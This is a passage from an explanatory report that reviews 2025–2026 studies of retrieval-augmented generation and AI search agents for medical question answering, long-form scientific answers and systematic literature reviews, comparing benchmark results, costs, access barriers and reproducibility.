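A second large study, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), also found little benefit from retrieval but attributed this to a different stage. It tested five open models on ten medical datasets, using four search methods and four document collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. Because the choice of search method and collection made so little difference, the researchers concluded that the main problem is the models' limited ability to use evidence.

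This doesn't necessarily follow, because switching collections would also make little difference if all of them returned mostly irrelevant passages, as in Kim's study. The one clear exception in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' results suggests that the search matters. On BioASQ, a set of expert questions based on PubMed articles, searching PubMed abstracts raised Llama 8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4, compared with an average gain of 1.2 points over all seven open-ended datasets. Like the QASA scores in the OpenScholar study, these scores depend on wording shared with a reference answer, so they are only a rough guide to quality.

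### Questions whose answers have changed

Retrieval should help most when the model's knowledge is out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) drew 16,501 questions from medical systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed over time. All eight models tested had memorized outdated information. Few questions in Kim's study depend on such recent changes.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether search solves the problem. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changed recommendations in clinical guidelines, with both the current recommendation and the one it replaced among the options. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered with and without two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. With the tools, the models were search agents rather than conventional RAG systems.

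| Accuracy | No search | ToolUniverse | Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, current guideline | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5, current guideline | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1, older guideline | 27.4% | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, older guideline | 37.7% | 51.9% | 43.6% |

For current guidelines, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of about 3 points. In one failure the researchers examined, the agent found the correct guideline but chose the wrong answer after a web search added other documents. They blame conflicts between the sources.

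Search helped in every case on questions about what an older guideline had recommended, which the models answered much less well without it. This fits the idea that retrieval is most useful when a model lacks the answer. The test may understate the benefit for new information, because some of its "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008 and were probably already in the models' training data.

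After finding the new guideline, a model must also use it to update the old recommendation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this step without a search. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant text from the new guideline, then asked them to write the updated recommendation. The test covered 1,709 changes, such as a new dose, a different treatment threshold or a narrower group of eligible patients.

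GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognized 98.0% of the changes, and 91.6% of its recommendations were clinically correct. But only 77.9% included every important part of the change, so even a perfect search would have left more than a fifth of its answers incomplete. A GPT-5 judge produced these scores. Two doctors who checked 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, found slightly fewer complete answers than the judge did.

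The doctors found that 144 of the 300 answers left out part of the change, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence. Across all 1,709 changes, this raised the share of correct answers from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of complete answers rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

### Medical studies in which retrieval helped

Retrieval worked much better when the system searched a single document that held the answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer. They tested five models with and without a system that searched the 156-page guideline and gave them the five best passages. Retrieval recall, measured from the search logs, was 92%, so the search rarely missed the text needed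 to answer a question.

The share of answers with invented or false content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and the answers became shorter, so extra length cannot explain the gain. Accuracy improved significantly in the three weaker models but not in DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5, which is consistent with what Kim's team found, but false content became less common in all five models.

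The test suited retrieval well because Vollmer and colleagues took the reference answers from the same guideline that the system searched. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or the quality of the evidence, and few models would get such details right without retrieval. But doctors who must follow the guideline need this information, so the results are relevant to practice.

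The scores for accuracy and false content came from a judge model. Human experts found a similar gain in accuracy, but their ratings are less reliable because they could tell which answers had used retrieval. They guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed.

Retrieval may also help with local knowledge, although the evidence is thin. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 52.2% to 65.6% on 488 questions. The developers warn that they knew what kinds of questions the test contained and could choose source documents to match. The result shows that the right documents help, but it does not show that a system would find them among millions of others.

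The same may be true of rare diseases, which models have had less chance to learn about. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, found that systems with added tools or training ranked the correct diagnosis first 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for models on their own. But the first group includes agents and specially trained models as well as RAG systems, so retrieval may account for only part of the difference.

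Retrieval can also help with ordinary exam questions. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that searching medical textbooks significantly improved models' answers to questions from the US licensing exam. The best setup rewrote the query and reranked the passages, much as Kim and colleagues did. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of dementia research, found only one study that had tested a RAG system, which was easier to use than the model alone but no more accurate.

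Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis across medicine that found RAG improved results on average, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35. At that ratio, a model that answered 60% of questions correctly on its own would answer about 67% correctly with retrieval. The average combines very different tasks, document collections and scoring methods, so it is weak evidence of whether retrieval would help a particular model with a particular kind of question.

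## Search agents on long answers and on short ones

In the medical study, conventional RAG searched once and found no evidence for about 59% of the must-have statements. A search agent can try again with different keywords or follow a useful paper's references. This clearly helps when the answer is in one hard-to-find paper, but the benefit is less certain for open-ended questions. In one 2025 comparison, a fixed pipeline outscored simple search agents running on the same models. In another test, the best commercial agent included only 39% of the key facts. Agents that answer short questions well also tend to write better long answers, but there are large exceptions.

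### PaperQA2 and the claim to exceed experts

The boldest early claim for search agents came from Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. In their agent, PaperQA2, the model has four tools and decides when to use each one:

- Paper search turns the question into keywords, collects candidate papers and splits them into passages.
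- Citation traversal adds papers that cite, or appear in the references of, papers that have already yielded relevant passages.
- Evidence gathering ranks the passages by vector similarity. A model then reads each of the top 30, summarizes what it contributes to the question and scores its relevance.
- Answer generation writes a response from the best summaries.

The most accurate runs averaged 1.26 searches per question, so the agent usually searched once. Even so, a version that always ran the same steps in the same order was significantly less accurate. Skarlinski and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's ability to change its keywords when it has found too few relevant papers. The summaries also helped, but only when a capable model wrote them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote them, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

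The claim to exceed experts rests partly on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. One asks by what factor active smell-receptor genes in mouse neurons increase their contact with certain regions of DNA. The question writers looked for obscure findings in recent papers that appeared in the main text but not in the abstract. They dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Respondents can also choose "insufficient information", so there are two scores:

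accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

precision = correct answers ÷ questions answered

This precision is unrelated to citations. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science took the same test. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did.

| | PaperQA2 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 67.7% |
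| Precision | 85.2% | 73.8% |

PaperQA2 was no better than the experts at finding answers. Its precision was higher because it declined to answer 21.9% of questions, while the experts declined about 8%, judging by their two scores. Declining to answer is useful in a research tool, but it is a narrower achievement than the paper's title suggests.

The second task was to write Wikipedia-style articles about 240 human genes. Experts graded 375 statements from these articles and Wikipedia's own without knowing which source each came from. Of PaperQA2's statements, 13.5% had citations that didn't support them and another 3.5% had no citation. For Wikipedia, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. This is good evidence that the agent's articles were better sourced than Wikipedia's. However, Wikipedia's contributors are not necessarily experts, and grading single statements doesn't measure how much an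 article leaves out.

The third task was to find contradictions in the literature. Skarlinski and colleagues turned half of the LitQA2 questions into true statements and half into false ones, then asked the system which statements were contradicted by published research. It judged 73% of the statements correctly and wrongly flagged only 7% of the true ones, so it must have caught just over half of the false ones. When they ran it on 93 biology papers, it reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them.

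PaperQA2's main strength on all three tasks was avoiding errors, and none of the tasks tested whether a long answer covered the core sub-questions. On OpenScholar's computer science questions, where the score rewarded coverage, PaperQA2 scored lower than OpenScholar-8B.

### The same agents on both kinds of question

*AstaBench*, which researchers at Ai2 published in October 2025, reports how the same agents did on a test of long answers and a test of short ones. The short-answer test has 75 LitQA2 questions whose source papers were available in full, and the score is the percentage answered correctly.

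The long test, ScholarQA-CS2, has 100 computer science questions that people had put to OpenScholar's public demo, such as "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" A judge model gives each answer four marks, and the score is their average:

score = (coverage + relevance + citation recall + citation precision) ÷ 4

For coverage, the judge marks each rubric item from 0 to 2, and essential items count double. Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. The citation measures give full credit only when the answer includes a supporting quote from the source, and half credit when the judge has to rely on the source's title.

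Many of the agents were basic search agents with no special instructions for scientific work. These are labeled "simple agent" in the table. Scores are out of 100, and costs are averages per question.

| System | Long answers | Short answers | Cost of a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simple agent | 79.8 | 82.7 | $0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, simple agent | 78.3 | 68.0 | $0.39 |
| o3, simple agent | 66.4 | 80.0 | $0.28 |
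| Claude 3.5 Haiku, simple agent | 66.3 | 32.0 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5-mini, simple agent | 26.7 | 74.7 | $0.03 |
| FutureHouse Crow, based on PaperQA2 | 81.1 | 72.0 | $0.11 |
| Perplexity deep research | 67.3 | 73.3 | $0.42 |
| You.com research | 55.0 | 8.0 | Not reported |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.4 | Not tested | $1.80 |

GPT-5 did well on both tests, but o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku tied on long answers and were 48 points apart on short ones. Across the 21 agents that worked the same way on both tests, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.47, or 0.67 without the simple GPT-5-mini agent. A short-answer test therefore gives some indication of how an agent will do on long answers, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two particular agents.

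Part of the mismatch is noise, because 75 questions are too few for a precise score. GPT-5's score of 82.7, for example, has a margin of error of 8.6 points. Another of Ai2's agents scored 70.7, more than 9 points below o3's own result in the table, even though it passes LitQA2 questions to a simple agent running on o3.

### Why the two rankings differ

The two tests reward different abilities. On LitQA2, an agent that fails to find the right paper has little to go on except the answer options. On an open-ended question, many papers may contain useful material, and the agent can write about whatever it finds or learned in training. The tests also cover different fields, so a model that is stronger in computer science than in biology will do better on the long test for that reason alone.

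An agent can also do well on multiple-choice questions even if its search is weak. In a related test, agents received LitQA2 questions without the answer options and had to list papers that might contain the answer. The right paper was among o3's first 30 for only 57.3% of questions, although o3 chose the right answer 80.0% of the time when it was given the options. The options may have helped it search, or let it rule out wrong answers without finding the paper.

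Some of the largest gaps may have little to do with research ability. *AstaBench* doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini scored 26.7 on long answers, but the margin of error of 7.4 points on 100 questions implies a standard deviation of about 38, which is very large for an average of 27. The average and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same if a third of the answers scored about 80 and the rest scored zero.

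This would make sense if GPT-5-mini often failed to submit its answer in the required format, which has separate fields for sections, citations and quotes. Ai2 used another model to convert reports from You.com, Perplexity, OpenAI and FutureHouse to this format, but apparently didn't do this for the simple agents' reports. GPT-5-mini scored 57.3 in a different kind of agent, which writes code to run its searches, so the low score can't be due to the model alone.

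You.com's 8.0 on short answers is also suspicious, since random guessing would score higher on most multiple-choice tests. The system may have declined to answer many questions or replied in an invalid format.

Perplexity's system did not return quotes, so under the citation rules it could get at most half marks for citation recall and precision. Even an otherwise perfect report would have scored (50 + 50 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4, or 75. The system's score of 67.3 is therefore much closer to its maximum than it appears in the table.

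### Fixed pipelines and repeated search

Ai2 also tested its own Scholar QA, which follows a fixed series of steps and is closer to conventional RAG than to a search agent.

| Long-answer score and cost | Simple agent | Scholar QA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3 ($0.39) | 86.2 ($0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 79.8 ($0.37) | 85.9 ($1.10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8 ($0.06) | 87.7 ($0.13) |

The fixed pipeline scored higher than the agent with all three models. Skarlinski and colleagues found the opposite on LitQA2, where the agent beat a fixed sequence of steps. A likely explanation is that a second search matters most when a single paper contains the answer.

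The Ai2 researchers write that citation scores drove the high totals of Scholar QA and two commercial products, Elicit and SciSpace, so Scholar QA's lead does not show that its reports were more complete. Ai2 built both the test and Scholar QA, and the rubrics draw on answers from the systems under test. To check for bias, the researchers rebuilt the rubrics, leaving out five systems one at a time. Coverage fell by an average of 2.5 points for Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace. That is about 0.6 points of the total score, too little to explain leads of 6 points or more.

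### How much of the long-answer score needs retrieval

Huang and colleagues, whose rubric training raised the ResearchQA score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, also tested that model on the 100 ScholarQA-CS2 questions. The model had no access to papers, so they left out the citation scores and averaged only coverage and relevance. Its average rose from 81.4 before the training to 85.8 after.

These scores are not comparable with *AstaBench* scores, which include citations and come from a different judge model. But they suggest that even a small model can earn much of the credit for content from memory. Citations make up half of the *AstaBench* score, and a model needs retrieval to earn that half. If Qwen3-4B got no marks for citations, its score of 81.4 on the other two parts would give it a total of 40.7.

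The 81.4 is an average of relevance and coverage, so it also doesn't show that the answers covered 81% of what they should. Relevance is probably easier to score well on, since an answer only has to stay on topic. A model that scored 95 for relevance and 68 for coverage would average 81.5.

The rubrics may favour what models already know. Ai2 took the rubric items from the answers of eight research systems and two models without retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. LitQA2's writers instead chose facts that a model was unlikely to have memorized. When Skarlinski and colleagues ran LitQA2, every retrieval system except Elicit beat the models without retrieval on both accuracy and precision. Retrieval therefore looks essential on the short-answer test and much less important for content on the long-answer one, partly because of how researchers built the two tests.

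The combined long-answer score is still a reasonable guide to which answers experts prefer. When experts clearly favoured one of two answers, the score agreed with them 68.1% of the time. None of its four parts alone agreed with them more than 63.5% of the time.

### Writing a paper's related-work section

In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested completeness more strictly by taking the key facts from researchers' own writing instead of AI answers. They gave each system the abstract of a new computer science paper and asked it to write the related-work section, which describes earlier research on the topic. They used 63 papers posted between April and June 2025. All the systems had to search through arXiv, and the researchers removed any results published after the paper whose section was being written.

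A judge model extracted key facts from the paper's original section and checked how many appeared in the system's version. It also picked out the important references in the original, meaning those that another source couldn't easily replace.

| System | Key facts included | Important references found | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 39.2% | 18.7% | 39.9% | 13.8% |
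| o3 search agent | 34.8% | 16.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 search agent | 30.7% | 13.1% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro search agent | 27.7% | 6.1% | 41.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 search agent | 26.5% | 5.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% |

OpenAI's product included the most key facts but had by far the lowest citation recall, even though this version of the measure also counts sources cited in the sentence before or after. The Claude agent's citations were much better, but it left out more than two-thirds of the facts.

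These coverage figures are far lower than search agents' scores of up to about 80% on ResearchQA's survey-based rubrics, but the tasks are very different. An abstract doesn't specify which earlier work the authors will discuss, and two experts could reasonably choose different papers. Missing 60% of the facts one team chose is therefore less serious than missing 60% of the core sub-questions in a clearly stated question.

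Patel and colleagues also report that no system exceeded 31% overall. This score is the geometric mean of seven measures (the seventh root of their product), so one very low measure can pull it down, and 31% doesn't mean that the best report was 31% complete. The lowest measure was usually "document importance", which compares how often other papers cite the system's sources with how often they cite the authors' sources. OpenAI's product scored 12.4% on it, and every other system scored below 3%.

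Leaving out document importance would reverse the order of the leading systems in the table. The Claude agent would score about 45%, the o3 agent 43% and OpenAI's product 36%. The scores for facts and citations are more informative than the overall ranking.

Another experiment separated search failures from writing failures. Patel and colleagues built their own system, which searches in up to two rounds, filters and ranks the results, and then writes the section. With GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, it included 30.7% of the key facts. Using a different search service raised this to 44.4%, and skipping the search and supplying all the authors' important references raised it to 52.8%.

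Better searching could therefore recover about 22 of the 69 missing percentage points, but nearly half of the facts were still absent when the system had the right papers. Some of these facts may have come from references that the judge model didn't rate as important. The rest were left out in the writing, which more searching would not fix. The weaker Llama 4 Scout gained less from the same references, rising from 24.1% to 35.0%.

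Repeated search did not guarantee better coverage here either. With Llama 4 Scout, a search agent included 19.3% of the key facts, while OpenScholar, which follows a more fixed procedure, included 27.8%.

The researchers later repeated the test with four of the systems on 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas, including physics, biology and economics. The results followed a similar pattern, and the systems still found few of the important references.

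These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better. Edison Scientific's leaderboard for LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, includes some later models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 40.4% in its basic form and 56.4% with tools and a high reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 led with 60.9%. These averages cover many kinds of task, and the two Gemini results differ in reasoning setting as well as tool use, so the scores are weak evidence about long answers.

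### What a search agent costs

More expensive systems did not reliably give better answers. On ScholarQA-CS2, OpenAI deep research cost $1.80 per question and scored 79.4. The simple GPT-5 agent scored about the same for $0.37, and Scholar QA with GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored 78.5 for just over one cent. Much of Scholar QA's advantage is in its citations, so it may be less good value for someone who cares mainly about coverage.

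On the related-work task, Patel and colleagues found that their own system with GPT-4.1 and o3 included 38.4% of the key facts, almost as many as OpenAI's product. Their system cost less than a quarter as much and took less than half the time.

An agent can cost more to run with a cheaper model. Llama 4 Scout has a much lower price per word than o3, but the simple agent cost $0.59 per long answer with Llama and $0.28 with o3. *AstaBench* reports that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck repeating them. The Llama agent also scored only 24.8, compared with 66.4 for the o3 agent.

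At these prices, a scientist could ask Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash the same question 14 times for the cost of one OpenAI report. Search agents' reports can vary a great deal between runs, so asking several times and comparing the answers may be a better use of the money.

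## Reviewing a whole literature

A systematic review aims to find every study relevant to a question, because a missing one could change the answer. This is harder than the tasks described so far. Experts often preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts, but its answers didn't have to draw on nearly every relevant paper.

In two detailed tests from 2026, AI tools missed a large share of the relevant studies. They couldn't open some articles, didn't find others, and left out some that they had found. These failures need different remedies. A library login greatly improved the search in one test. It would not have helped in the other, where GPT-5.4 received every eligible study and nothing else but still left out about half.

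### Searching for 102 known articles

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) checked AI tools against a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led that review. A search of four sources for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" found 102 peer-reviewed articles, of which the review classed 18 as substantial, meaning that the plume was their subject or integral to their argument. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

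In July and August 2026, the researchers gave five tools the same prompt, which named the four sources and asked for as many of these articles as possible.

| Tool | Model | Articles found, out of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |

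Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its web browser. Together, the five tools found 57 of the articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so its true count may be higher. The researchers also tried a sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, but excluded its search because it had used the published review's dataset.

A reviewer could do without many of the passing mentions, so 102 may be too demanding a target. But even the best tool missed a third of the 18 substantial articles, and the worst found only 4.

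### Articles the tools could not open

To measure the effect of access, Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the two coding agents twice with identical prompts, once without a login and once logged in to the University of Manchester's library. With the login, Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Lack of access therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the articles Codex had missed and three-quarters of those Claude Code had missed.

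Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, which hosts 62 of the 102 articles. Codex found 21 of these without the login and 53 with it, while Claude Code found 12 without it and 53 with it. The researchers ran each version only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the increase because a subscription should matter most for journals like these.

The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before login. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. Signing in got the agents past some of these blocks as well as paywalls, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from subscriptions alone.

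A test on one topic can show that such barriers exist and how they work, but not how large their effect usually is. A login would probably matter less in a field where most papers are free to read. One run per tool is also too few to rank the tools, especially since the five original searches did not all start with the same browser settings and logins.

Poor access can also skew a review towards recent work. Without controlled access, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) warns that AI-written reviews tend to exclude books, chapters and older papers. The login removed this bias for Codex, which then found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onward. Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles but 93% of the newer ones.

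To deal with access failures, a scientist can run the agent while signed in to a library, check its search record for sites that blocked it, and search those sites by hand. The problem could still get worse. Aaron Tay, an academic librarian, argues in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that publishers have a strong commercial incentive to close off the abstracts and full texts that AI search engines depend on. Tay suggests that models could connect directly to publishers' content instead of relying on one giant index.

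### Articles the searches missed

Even with the login, Codex missed 20 articles and Claude Code missed 23. Some of these may have been almost impossible to find by searching for a phrase. Wiley provides articles published in the journal *Weather* before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. In the original searches, the five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of 11 from other journals.

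The number of articles an agent finds also depends on the database it searches. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. An agent that relied on Web of Science would miss most of the articles even with a subscription.

Other tests suggest that search failures are common. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven agents on finding pre-2005 papers about how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Even the best agent missed about half of the references experts had chosen. A paywall doesn't always stop an agent from finding a paper, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or paywalled.

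The results were worse in *TaxoBench* (2026), which compared the papers agents found with those that experts cited in published surveys. The best agent in the main test, o3, found 20.9% of the cited papers. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise.

Repeated searches may still miss relevant papers. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find papers that inspire new research, which is a different goal from reviewing a literature. About half of the target papers did not appear in any of an agent's searches. About two-thirds of those that did appear came from the first search. In the runs the researchers traced, later searches missed target papers because the agents had narrowed them to a subtopic. A broader set of queries may therefore be more useful than a longer series of increasingly specific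 ones.

Search can work much better when the collection is fixed and the encoder suits the task. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a test from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of the same question. Researchers first set rules for which studies are eligible, covering the people studied, the treatment or exposure, the comparison and the outcome.

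The question for one of these reviews was whether continuing antidepressants after recovery prevents relapse. A trial of the same drugs in people who are still depressed would be on topic but ineligible. Each system received a question like this with its eligibility details, searched the same collection of 140,585 PubMed records, and wrote a report listing the studies it had included. Because the collection was shared, differences in library access could not affect the comparison.

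The researchers tested three ways of searching on 86 of the meta-analyses:

| Search method | Eligible studies among the top 100 results |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 64.6% |
| General-purpose encoder | 77.8% |
| Encoder trained on other meta-analyses | 84.2% |

The trained encoder found 91.7% of the eligible studies in its top 200 results. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than searching the whole literature. The researchers had built much of the collection by searching PubMed for the studies the original reviews included. They also counted only the studies they could match to a PubMed record, which left out about a third of those listed in the test reviews.

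Retrieving a high share of the eligible studies also meant retrieving many irrelevant papers. The average list of 200 contained about 17 eligible studies and 183 other papers, so the model still had to select which ones to use.

### Studies the models found but left out

Xie, Su and colleagues combined the three search methods with three models to make nine versions of conventional RAG. Each version gave the model 200 titles and abstracts and had it write the report in one step. The researchers also built ProtoMA, a system that follows the stages of a meta-analysis. It writes several queries, screens the results against the eligibility rules, extracts information from the studies it keeps, and writes the report.

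These are the results with the best search method, including those for GPT-Researcher, a search agent:

| System | Eligible studies retrieved | Eligible studies in the report | Listed studies that were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional RAG, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% |
| Conventional RAG, GLM-5.1 | 91.7% | 51.0% | 73.5% |
| Conventional RAG, GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% |
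| ProtoMA, GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% |

The nine conventional RAG versions included 41.5% to 51.2% of the eligible studies. None of the systems came close to using everything it had retrieved.

The researchers simulated a perfect search to find out whether better searching would help. They put every eligible study at the top of GPT-5.4's list of 200, but the share of them in its report rose only from 48.4% to 48.6%. When they gave the model only the eligible studies, the share was 48.0%. GPT-Researcher's share rose more, from 30.3% to 48.8%, when eligible studies came first in its search results, but its report still left out about half of them.

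GPT-5.4 may have misjudged the studies or simply kept its list short. With conventional RAG, its reports named about 10 studies on average, although the prompt set no limit and the average review had 19.5 eligible ones. Unclear criteria were probably not the main cause, because the model included almost the same share (47.4%) when the researchers withheld the original reviewers' detailed criteria and had it write its own.

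ProtoMA gives more direct evidence of poor screening because it makes a separate decision about each paper. It kept only 49% of the eligible studies it had retrieved. However, for screening it was given at most the first 500 characters of each abstract, which is often too little to show how a study was designed. The original reviewers could also consult full texts. The result therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would screen papers if it were given complete abstracts or full texts.

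By contrast, the tools in the Spanish plume test counted too many articles as important. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three of them PDFs of all 102 articles and asked for a database with one row per article.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles identified | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 65 of 84 (77%) | 34 of 84 (40%) |
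| "Substantial" labels that were correct | 21% | 22% | 35% |

Codex identified all 18 substantial articles, but it called 84 of the 102 articles substantial, and a tool that gave every article this label would also have identified all 18. The line between a passing mention and a substantial one is partly a matter of judgement, and the test counts the original reviewers' choices as correct. Even so, a scientist using Codex's labels would have to sort through most of the collection.

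A person needs to check which studies belong in the review, ideally by reading the full text, because a library login or a better search engine would not fix these errors. Some of this checking is easier if each row of the database includes a quotation and page number, because a program can check that the quotation is real. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched its article word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. But an accurate quotation does not guarantee a sound judgement, since Codex still misclassified 79% of the passing mentions.

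### Drawing conclusions from the evidence

The same three tools also wrote syntheses of the Spanish plume literature, organized around ten themes. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing which tool had written it. One was Schultz, and the other was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review.

| Average rating out of 5 | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
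|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated by Schultz | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, rated by Anderson-Frey | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Insight, rated by Schultz | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Insight, rated by Anderson-Frey | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated accuracy above insight for every tool, although Schultz's two ratings for Claude Code were almost equal. Across all the qualities, Schultz ranked Claude Code first and Anderson-Frey ranked Codex first, so the ratings don't show which tool is best. The low scores for insight may also reflect the prompt, which had strict rules against unsupported statements but did not ask for interpretation.

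Some of the errors would be hard for a non-specialist to notice. One synthesis described the plume as a layer of warm, moist air, as do several articles in the collection. The original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Finding more articles would not necessarily correct this mistake, because it is in the literature itself.

The tools also overstated how far researchers agree. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", even though the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

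Citing more articles did not show better judgement about which ones mattered. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles in total. Codex cited 27 and missed five of the substantial ones, including four from 2020 or later.

The tools did better when asked what research should come next. Codex and Claude Code both suggested tracing where the air in a plume comes from and studying what sets off the storms, as the published review had. But the researchers had based four of the ten themes on concerns from that review, so the prompt had already pointed the tools towards some of its ideas.

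Xie, Su and colleagues used a simpler test of conclusions. They labelled each original meta-analysis as positive, negative or mixed, and checked whether the AI report's conclusion fell in the same category. It did between 51.2% and 61.6% of the time, depending on the system. With only 86 reviews, the margin of error is about 10 points, so no system was clearly the best.

Including more of the evidence didn't clearly improve the verdicts. With keyword search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro included 45.4% of the eligible studies and matched the verdict 59.3% of the time. With the best search method, both figures were 51.2%. Across all the systems, the reports covered between 27% and 36% of the original reviews' key findings. The systems didn't have to pool results statistically, so the test doesn't show whether they can calculate a combined effect correctly.

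### Repeating the same search

A systematic review should also be reproducible, so that another team following the same method would find the same studies. Leon and Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely available AI tools. They asked for papers in ordinary language and also searched the Scopus database using Boolean queries, which join keywords with terms such as AND and OR.

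Leon and Kudelka did sixteen runs across four tools and two methods, collected up to 20 records in each, and compared them with a set that a librarian had built from three databases. Requests in ordinary language often produced too few papers, faulty references and little overlap with the librarian's set. Boolean queries gave more complete results and more verifiable records, but the results still changed between runs. Even when every paper in a list is real and correctly described, the same tool can therefore produce a different list next time. Sixteen runs are too few to measure this variation precisely for any one tool.

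Combining reports from several runs or systems can cover more of the literature. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes repeated runs of deep research tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, in which identical prompts produced reports with few references in common. Pooling the runs roughly doubled coverage. In the *MetaSyn* test, the combined reports of twelve systems included 75.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 51.2% for the best single system. However, someone must then screen a longer list, including every ineligible paper that any of the systems chose.

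It is also hard to know when to stop repeating a search. In the cybersecurity test by Pykälä and Kaski, Google's system was still naming new organizations, products and other entities after ten runs. A scientist who sees few new papers in a second or third run has some evidence that the search is nearly complete, but a tool blocked from a publisher's site could miss the same articles every time.

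Another approach is to make the runs more alike. Zhai and colleagues had a search agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. Early in each run, they also had it draft several sets of search queries and keep only the queries that appeared in every set. On a scale where 0 means identical runs, average variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The test used only 20 questions with checkable answers, so it's unclear whether the method suits a systematic review. Keeping only the shared queries could make a search more repeatable but discard an unusual query that would have found a missing study.

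## Tests that trace answers back to their sources

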